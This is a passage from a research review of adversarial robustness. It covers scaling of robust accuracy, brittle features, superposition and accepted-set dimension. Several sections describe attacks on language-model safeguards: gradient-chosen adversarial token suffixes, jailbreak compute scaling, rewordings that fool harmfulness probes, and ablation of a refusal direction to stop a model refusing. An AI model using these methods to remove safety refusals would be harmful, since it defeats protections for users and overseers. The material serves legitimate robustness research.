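Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are positive constants estimated from the results. A larger network reduces only the middle term, so the loss cannot fall below *E* + *B*/*D*^β if the data stay the same. With good generated pictures, the best use of additional compute was to increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate.

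By this standard, the 267-million-parameter network was too large for the amount of data it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher than the larger network. Their best result was 73.71%, from a network with about 365 million parameters that trained on 300 million distinct images and used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

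These results do not fit well with *n* × *d* as a practical threshold. Even with an effective dimension of only 10, 300 million pictures would require 3 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the best network had. The results don't contradict the theorem, because a network that sees most pictures only once or twice has little opportunity to memorise their labels. But under the law, a smooth fit needs more parameters as the dataset grows, whereas in these experiments more data made robustness easier to achieve.

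Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, made the most direct comparison of size with training time. They used vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Their smaller model reached 71.31%. A model with more than three times as many parameters reached 72.17% after the same number of training steps, while the smaller model reached 72.52% when trained three times as long. The two changes used about the same compute, so training longer was slightly more effective. The larger model reached 74.97% with five times the original training length.

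The choice of training data made a much bigger difference. With model size and training length fixed, the smaller transformer reached 56.9% when trained only on real pictures and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the pictures were generated. Both results are against a slightly weaker attack. Some of this gain may not carry over to other pictures, because the generated data may partly prepare a network for this particular test. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that training on only the 1% of generated pictures most similar to the test pictures can give about the same robustness as training on the full generated set.

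The top score on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, was still 75.28% when Bunzel compiled its results in July 2026, and the newest entry was from 2024. Amini and colleagues had reached that score by suppressing small variations in the internal features of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which added 1.6 points without making the network larger.

A perfect score may be impossible on this benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. If people could classify all the remaining test pictures, their average score would also be about 90%.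 That number is rough because there were so few judges and the human ones were all from the same team, but it suggests that some of the remaining errors occur because the benchmark lets attacks change the pictures too much.

### Size and data on ImageNet

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) increased model size, data and training time much further on ImageNet. Adversarial training on large images takes a lot of compute, so they ran most of it on shrunken images with weak attacks, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with stronger attacks. The table gives their results against a 20-step attack at the usual limit of 4/255. The parameter counts for the two larger designs are the standard ones.

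| Parameters | Distinct training pictures | Pictures shown in training | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 million | 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| about 300 million | 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| about 630 million | 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| about 300 million | 13 million | 0.29 billion | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| about 300 million | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 3.4 | 58.3% |
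| about 630 million | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| about 300 million | 400 million | 2.6 billion | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| about 630 million | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% |

On the smallest dataset, a sevenfold increase in parameters added only 2.4 points. Training the 300-million-parameter network on ten times as many distinct pictures added 1.4 points with no additional compute, and training it for longer added another 2.2. The 630-million-parameter network gained 13.3 points from more data and longer training. Larger networks benefited more from larger datasets. Going from 300 to 630 million parameters added 0.2 points with 1.3 million pictures, but 2.2 points with 13 million pictures and longer training.

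Their largest network had about 1 billion parameters and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its scores. The previous best was 59.6%, from a network with a fifth of the parameters and a twelfth of the compute. Most of that improvement came with the data, since the 630-million-parameter network reached 69.8% after training on the same pictures. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised the figure to 71.54% in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, and they credit both generated pictures and larger models. RobustBench lists neither result, and its top ImageNet score is 62.12%.

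These results show that networks of existing sizes could be made much more robust. They don't settle whether a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10 billion parameters, because the networks tested are at least ten times smaller and still fail on more than a quarter of the images.

One comparison points the other way. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing image models and found that a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point drop in the attacks' success rate, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in training data. However, the attacks were visible changes, such as geometric patterns drawn over the picture, and the study did not search for the most damaging change to each image. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. The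 result suggests that larger models cope better with unusual pictures, but it has little bearing on robust accuracy.

### Language models with and without adversarial training

Text has no obvious equivalent of changing every pixel by a small amount, so Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, let the attacker add a short string of tokens to the input. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most tasks were binary classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam or which of two replies is less harmful. Their strongest attack used the model's gradients to choose ten tokens. They counted it as successful when the model classified the original input correctly but the altered one incorrectly.

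Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that involved picking the longer of two words. Larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 were steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but these models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it.

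Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size, including one with only 7.6 million parameters. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, but they used more compute overall because each example took more compute to process.

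Larger models did generalise somewhat further from the attack they had trained on. When the attacker inserted the tokens shortly before the end of the input, instead of at the very end as in training, the larger models kept most of their robustness and some of the smaller ones stopped improving. No model kept much of its robustness when the tokens came at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the compute for training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the compute for the attack. Attacks did require more compute relative to defence as models grew, and if this trend continued, defence would eventually require less compute than attack. That is an extrapolation, since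 the adversarially trained models had at most 11.6 billion parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise finds that attacks on larger Qwen2.5 chat models require more compute, but that resistance to jailbreaks does not improve to the same extent and depends on the type of attack.

### How much capacity robustness requires

A theoretical result helps explain why small networks can fail at robust classification even when the labels contain no noise. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructs tasks for which a simple classifier is accurate, even with random noise in the inputs, but only a more complex classifier withstands adversarial perturbations.

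For example, suppose an input consists of 10,000 values, each +1 or −1, and each value matches the label with probability 0.6. The values sum to about 2,000 for one label and −2,000 for the other, so the sign of the sum is almost always correct. An attacker who can move every value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 5,000 and reverse the answer. Changing the weights in the sum cannot reliably prevent this. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes the attack, but the rounding takes an additional layer of neurons. In some of Nakkiran's other examples, the robust classifier has to be exponentially more complex than the simple one.

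Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, distinguish between robustness on training examples and on new ones. If two classes of inputs lie well apart, a network of moderate size can classify all its training examples robustly. For some such data, however, low error on new examples under attack requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the input dimension, even if a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with that smaller number instead. These are worst cases, and real tasks can be far easier. The two tight clusters used earlier to illustrate early stopping have a robust classifier with only 100 parameters.

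Together, the theory and the experiments support a weak form of the first premise. On some tasks, models below a minimum size can classify ordinary inputs but fail under attack, as experiments on MNIST have shown. The minimum depends on the task and the attack, and no formula yet predicts it for real data. Above that size, more parameters help mainly when the training includes strong attacks and enough varied data. A developer whose model fails under attack therefore cannot conclude from the failure alone that the model is too small.

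## Robust features and brittle features

A model of any size may also fail under attack because it relies on the wrong patterns in its input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that photographs contain useful but brittle features, which ordinary training gives a model no reason to avoid. The second premise adds that robust features need more dimensions.

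### Useful, robust and brittle features

Take a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an input into a number, rescaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. It might measure how furry an animal looks. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change to each input:

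$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Here Δ is the set of allowed changes. A useful feature is brittle if the second average is below zero, meaning an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong label more than to the right one. Because the definition depends on Δ, a feature can be robust against one set of changes and brittle against another.

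Adversarial training discourages brittle features because it computes the loss on attacked inputs. A model that stops using these features loses some of the information in its training data, so Ilyas and colleagues expect it to need more examples. This is consistent with the large gains from extra data on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Two experiments with altered training pictures

Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to filter out brittle features, since nobody can list all the features in a photograph and delete the brittle ones. They first adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, limiting each change to a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per colour value if the attacker spreads it evenly. For each training picture, they then took a second picture at random and adjusted it in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's last hidden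 layer as the first picture did. They gave the adjusted picture the first picture's label. Because they chose the second picture without regard to that label, patterns that the robust network ignores should reveal little about the label.

They trained a new classifier on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

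| Training | Unaltered pictures | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The second classifier became partly robust without training on any attacked images, so the choice of data alone can affect robustness. But at the larger perturbation limit, its robust accuracy was less than a third of the adversarially trained network's.

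The second experiment tested whether brittle features are enough to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training picture, made a change of length 0.5 or less that caused an ordinary network to classify the picture as the target, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. With randomly chosen targets, a classifier trained on this set got 63.3% of the unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. The same method got 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

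In a stricter version of the experiment, the target was always the next class in the list, so every picture labelled "cat" showed a bird. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would call birds cats and get almost every test picture wrong. The trained classifier labelled 43.7% of test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version. It must have learned a good deal from the tiny changes, and what it learned also works on ordinary photographs.

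Shared brittle features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

### Objections and the authors' reply

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on these experiments in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a small change to a picture can contain a faint trace of a robust feature. He trained a simple classifier using only ten provably robust features. When trained on the pictures with random targets, it classified 23.5% of the test set correctly, so brittle features do not explain all of the 63.3%. When trained on the next-class pictures, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh accepted that brittle features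 plausibly account for most of the original result with those pictures.

Other adversarial examples involve no useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fool one network but leave ten separately trained networks correct. His attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time. The same pictures fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for pictures from a standard attack. When he repeated the next-class experiment with his pictures, the new classifier got 2.5% of the test set right.

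Nakkiran also ran the next-class experiment with standard attacks, and his results suggest that a network's reliance on brittle features depends on the attack. When the attack limited the change to each colour value, the classifier gave the true class for 23.7% of test pictures and the class expected from the visible shapes for 40.4%. When the attack limited the Euclidean size of the whole change, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%.

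In another of Nakkiran's examples, a classifier must tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels flipped. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A standard network that had memorised 10,000 training labels misclassified almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. The law of robustness also concerns networks that fit noisy labels.

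The definition of a brittle feature also has a flaw. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) demonstrates it by mixing a robust, useful feature with a useless one. For example, one input value might be +3 or −3 depending on the label, and another might be random noise with a typical size of 0.01. Multiplying the noise by 300 and adding it to the first value gives a sum that still tends to agree with the label, but an attacker who changes the noise value by 0.02 shifts the sum by 6, enough to reverse its sign on average. The definition therefore classes the sum as brittle, although all of its information about the label comes from the robust value. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because brittle features in this sense exist in every dataset.

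Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted much of this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They said they had meant only that many adversarial examples exploit brittle features, not that all do, and that fixing faults such as overfitting would therefore not be enough. They agreed that the definition was too loose but argued that mixtures like Goh's could not explain the next-class result. The attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture, so a new classifier would connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary pictures. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer nor teach a new network anything useful, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

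In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected that brittle features are shortcuts that help mainly with the kind of training that produced them. They filtered pictures in the same way but also trained networks on them without labels, for instance by having a network fill in hidden parts of a picture. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. With CIFAR-10 pictures filtered by a robust network, the classifier kept at least 79% of the accuracy it had with the original pictures, whatever the training method. With pictures filtered by an ordinary network, it kept only 31% under the worst training method. Ordinary training on the robustly filtered pictures gave a robust accuracy of only about 12% at the 4/255 limit, so filtering the data is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

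Recent papers still distinguish robust from brittle features, but the distinction does not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not directly use brittle features "adversarial bugs". *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that brittle features are useful for classifying medical images too, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that they can mislead ordinary classifiers even on unaltered photographs.

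### One strong feature and many weak ones

None of these experiments shows whether robust features take more dimensions than brittle ones. An earlier paper, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), describes a task in which one can calculate the answer. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has many weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean slightly above zero for one label and slightly below zero for the other.

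Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other. The sign of a single feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean on one side, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time.

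If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, the mean of the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because that feature moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. The same is true for any shift smaller than 1.

No classifier can be both very accurate and robust on this task. After the attack, a typical input has a correct strong feature and 10,000 weak features that look exactly like those of the other label. Unaltered inputs show the same pattern when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy has to classify by the weak features in almost all of those cases, so it will also do so under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of *e* on unaltered inputs has an accuracy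 of at most 19*e* under attack. For example, 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" proves that the training method decides which features a standard linear classifier uses. If the weak features have a mean of at least 0.04, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs and less than 1% on attacked inputs. Adversarial training gives 95% on both.

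In this task, the robust classifier uses one feature and the brittle one uses 10,000, the opposite of what the second premise predicts. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, similarly assume few robust features and many brittle ones. They prove that ordinary training of a small network mainly learns the brittle features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained a toy network with 30 strong and 70 weak features and found that adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This also reduced superposition (storing more features than a network has dimensions). All three examples have few robust features by design, so they are weak evidence about photographs, but they do show that robust features need not take more dimensions.

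### The same example under other attacks

The remaining calculations in this example are ours, not those of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose that instead of shifting every feature, the attacker can delete one by setting it to zero. If the attacker deletes the strong feature, the classifier that relies on it can only guess, while the one that averages the weak features is unaffected. Deleting a single weak feature makes no noticeable difference to either classifier.

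An attacker who chooses which weak features to delete before seeing any input would have to remove about 7,000 of them to bring the averaging classifier down to 95% accuracy. An attacker who sees each input first could overturn a typical decision by deleting only the 110 or so values that most favour the right answer. Spreading evidence over many features therefore protects a classifier against the loss of a few features but makes it vulnerable to small changes in all of them.

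A third attack resembles direction ablation. The averaging classifier adds up 10,000 features, but its output depends on only one direction in the input space, the one in which all the weak features rise together. If an attacker removes each input's component along this direction, the average is always zero. The weak features then carry no information about the label, because they differ between the two classes only along this direction.

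The last column of the table shows the results for a classifier that adds ten times the average to the strong feature. The scaled average contributes about 0.3, which is too little to outweigh the strong feature but enough to determine the answer if the strong feature is missing.

| Change to the input | Average of weak features | Strong feature | Strong feature + 10 × average |
|---|---|---|---|
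| None | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |
| Shift every feature by 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% | 95% |
| Delete the strong feature | 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Remove the direction of the average | 50% | 95% | 95% |

The combined classifier withstands each of these attacks when it is used alone, because the features left intact serve as a backup. It fails if the attacker both deletes the strong feature and shifts the others. It also fails if the attacker removes the direction of the combined sum, because any classifier that adds up weighted features depends on a single direction.

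*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) supports the contrast between the first two attacks. It shows that the best choice of weights depends on whether the attacker's limit applies to the total change or to each value separately. If the total is limited, the attacker does best to change only the feature with the largest weight, so evenly spread weights are safest. If each value is limited separately, the damage grows with the sum of the weights, so it is safer to use few features. In the example above, overturning a typical average takes a total change of about 300 but a change of only about 0.03 per feature, compared with 1 on either measure for the strong feature.

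Demontis and colleagues tested this on spam filters and on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker usually changes a few words or keywords. The classifier with the most even weights lost accuracy most slowly. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) had already studied attackers who delete features, and for the same reason warned against giving any single feature too much weight.

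### Brittle cues in the wording of a prompt

For refusal, the label is whether a request is harmful, and a natural set of allowed changes is every rewording that keeps the meaning. A brittle feature would then be a cue in the wording, such as the word "kill" or a phrasing typical of harmful questions.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes rely on such cues. Probes are simple classifiers that try to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by reading a language model's activations. The paper tested them on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections as their training data, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the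 familiar collections.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) likewise found that unrelated words such as "say" and "top" were among those that most strongly triggered its probes.

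These results show that a detector of harmful requests can appear excellent while depending on brittle cues. They are weaker evidence about refusal itself, because a probe is a separate classifier and the model may use better information than the probe does. The tests also used different prompts and fixed rewordings, whereas the definition of a brittle feature requires a search for the worst rewording.

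### Whether a refusal direction is a brittle feature

The projection of a prompt's activations onto a refusal direction is a number that the model computes from the prompt, so it counts as a feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. It is useful because harmful and harmless prompts generally differ along that direction. It is brittle against rewording if it depends on cues like those above. Researchers can test this by rewording prompts and measuring how much the projection changes.

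The definition doesn't cover direction ablation, because it lets an attacker change only the input *x*, not the function *f*. Ablation changes the computation so that *f* gives the same value for every prompt. One could extend the definition by treating the activations as the input and adding ablation to the allowed changes. The feature would then agree with the label exactly as often as expected by chance, which would make it neither robust nor brittle. If the attacker could also push activations along the direction, the feature would become brittle.

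But under that extension, almost any feature that corresponds to a direction would be brittle. Reversing the direction for "furry" in an image classifier can make that feature misleading too, however well it withstands changes to the picture. It is therefore more accurate to say that a refusal direction fails under ablation than to call it brittle. This failure is no evidence that the direction depends on superficial cues. A model could detect harm from the real meaning of a request, pass the result along a single direction, and still stop refusing when someone removes that direction.

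The toy example suggests why methods from image classification might not solve this problem. Adversarial training against small shifts made the classifier rely on one strong feature instead of 10,000 weak ones, which left it more vulnerable to having a feature deleted. Similarly, training a language model on reworded prompts could make its refusal direction more reliable without making that direction any harder to remove.

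Spreading refusal over more activations would not necessarily protect it from ablation. A refusal direction in a space of 2,048 activations can draw a little on each, just as the average draws on every weak feature, and still be removed in one operation. Protection requires backup evidence along other directions, and later layers must be able to use that evidence without first merging it into a single direction. The number of backups needed depends on how many directions an attacker can find and remove.

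## Whether robust models use more dimensions or fewer

Toy tasks built with few robust features cannot show whether robust networks in general use few dimensions. Several groups have studied this in trained networks, but they measured different things, including the range of inputs a network accepts, the number of features it stores and the number of directions its activations use. Some of these measures fall when a network becomes robust, and others rise.

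### The dimension of the accepted set

The largest change is in the accepted set, the inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. Salvatore and colleagues measured this set for 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an undefended one to several with a robust accuracy above 70%. For each class, they started with up to a million images of random noise and repeatedly adjusted each image in the direction that most increased the network's confidence in that class, until it exceeded 90%. They then calculated the participation ratio of the resulting images.

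The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the undefended network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The estimates based on nearest neighbours were 500 or more, about 150 and about 20, respectively. Nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional accepted sets, so the drop seems to be a by-product of training for robustness.

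Moderate robustness did not greatly reduce the participation ratio in every class. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the participation ratio for deer was 80, and some samples were recognisable as deer, dogs or horses.

The pattern also appears in larger images. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80%. An undefended network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs, and more robust networks again had lower ratios. The team also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, by sampling images that matched captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as well as real photographs usually do. These images had a participation ratio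 above 135,000, and a caption of random letters gave the same result.

### Distance and dimension

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples will persist until accepted sets have about as few dimensions as the sets of images that people recognise. They support this with a simple model in which the accepted set is a solid ellipsoid with *d* dimensions, placed at random in an input space with *D* dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

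$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right)^2$$

where *R* is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term arises because the ellipsoid is flat in *D* − *d* directions, and two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The second term applies when the picture lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In simulations with *D* = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072. Actual networks showed a similar trend. The squared distance from noise to the accepted set was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances.

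The model explains why an accepted set that nearly fills the input space is dangerous, but not why its dimension must be as low as 10. At the usual limit of 8/255, an attack can change a picture by a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The first term alone exceeds 3 whenever the ellipsoid has fewer than 3,054 dimensions. An ellipsoid with 2,000 dimensions would already be much farther away than an attack can move a picture, and going from 250 dimensions to 10 would only increase the squared distance from about 470 to 510.

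The sampling method also links dimension to distance. If a noise picture needs only a tiny change before the network confidently labels it "cat", the changed picture is still mostly noise, so the samples keep the high participation ratio of noise. We calculate that a million pictures of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 on ImageNet. The figures for undefended networks are almost the same. They show that nearly every noise picture is close to one the network confidently labels "cat", which is largely what the short distance already shows.

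The confidence threshold may exaggerate the difference between networks. Robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident about test pictures they classify correctly, while undefended networks are often more than 95% confident. A threshold of 90% therefore selects unusually extreme inputs for a robust network. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks that hide their gradients because sampling from them would have taken much more compute. Their sampling also failed for one class in each of two networks.

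Earlier work found the opposite correlation. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) estimated the dimension of the accepted set by searching random flat slices of the input space for a confidently classified picture. If the search succeeds in slices with fewer dimensions, the accepted set must have more. Networks that coped better with random noise and other common distortions had higher-dimensional accepted sets, as did wider networks. A network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels had lower-dimensional ones. None of these tests involved an attacker, so they do not contradict the later results, but they show that a lower dimension is not a sign of robustness in general.

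A classifier can be robust even if its accepted set is high-dimensional. Nakkiran's task of telling all-black pictures from all-white ones is a simple example. A classifier can decide by average brightness alone, and an attacker would have to change every pixel by about half its range to reverse the answer. This classifier accepts as "white" any picture that is bright enough on average, including most kinds of bright static, so its accepted set is restricted in only one direction out of 3,072. The set lies close to random noise, but robustness on this task depends only on its distance from all-black pictures, which is large.

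### Superposition

Other studies count the features inside a network. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that features interfere with one another. Suppose a layer with two activations stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The network reads each feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. If the first two features are both 0.5 and the third is absent, the activations are (0.5, 0.5), and the network reads the third feature as 0.71 instead of 0.

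Such false readings usually stay small because most features are absent from any one input, but an attacker can make them add up. If a feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising each of the others by 0.05 raises the first feature's reading by 0.5.

The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example like this one. To make the network mistake the first feature for the second, an attacker moves the activations along (−1, 1). Changing the third feature does not help, because its direction is perpendicular to that movement. If the third direction were (0.71, −0.71) instead, reducing the third feature would help the attack. Both networks store three features in two dimensions, but they have different weaknesses.

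### Superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features appear less often, interference between them causes less error, so the network stores more of them. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features appeared to control the amount of superposition, and found that networks with more of it were generally easier to attack. When they trained the same networks adversarially, the networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared closely, the average interference in the robust network was about half that in the ordinary one.

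Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition. In their task, each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network has to pass this information through a narrow layer. A formula gives the correct answer, so they could check whether an attack had fooled the network or had changed which class was correct. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

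That experiment widened the layer, so it changed the network's capacity as well as the overlap. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this objection and notes that nobody has shown whether less overlap at the same capacity would improve robustness without harming performance. Stevinson and colleagues partly addressed the problem by varying the number of classes while keeping the layer the same width.

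| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

At both widths, robust accuracy falls steeply as more classes share each dimension. But tasks with more classes are also harder, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate superposition either. When classes share dimensions, the wider layer is more robust at the same ratio of classes to dimensions. Even with one class per dimension, robust accuracy is below 100%, probably because the network makes some mistakes without any attack.

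Elimadi asked why adversarial training reduces superposition. Besides the experiment with 30 strong and 70 weak features, he trained networks on 100 features of equal strength. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one. The dropped features had more harmful interference with the rest. The features that the adversarially trained network kept tended to come in opposite pairs. When one feature in a pair is active, it pushes the other's reading below zero, and the network's output stage removes negative readings.

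Both results have limits. Elimadi chose sparsity levels at which the effect appears and left out more extreme ones at which ordinary and adversarially trained networks behave alike. His formula for interference, as printed, compares the 20 compressed values instead of the 100 features, so the finding about interference is less certain than the count of dropped features. In the experiment with strong and weak features, the strong ones were 30 times as large. No weak feature could exceed 0.2, and we estimate that the attack had a total size of about 1. That is enough to overwrite any weak feature, so it is unsurprising that the network dropped all 70 weak features.

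### Features and directions in image classifiers

The toy result does not carry over directly to real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlap between classes predicted well which other classes an attack would affect. Widening the layer to ten dimensions raised accuracy on unaltered images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under a weak attack (2/255) rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Superposition in this layer influences the form an attack takes. Removing most of it did not make the classifier robust, though other layers may still have had a lot of superposition.

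Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate their number with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis applied this method to ImageNet classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of dictionary items, the autoencoder described the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because activations could become easier to describe for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition in these classifiers and see whether robustness improved.

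Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that the effect can go either way. They calculated each dictionary item's share *p* of the total activity and defined the effective number of features as

$$F=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right)$$

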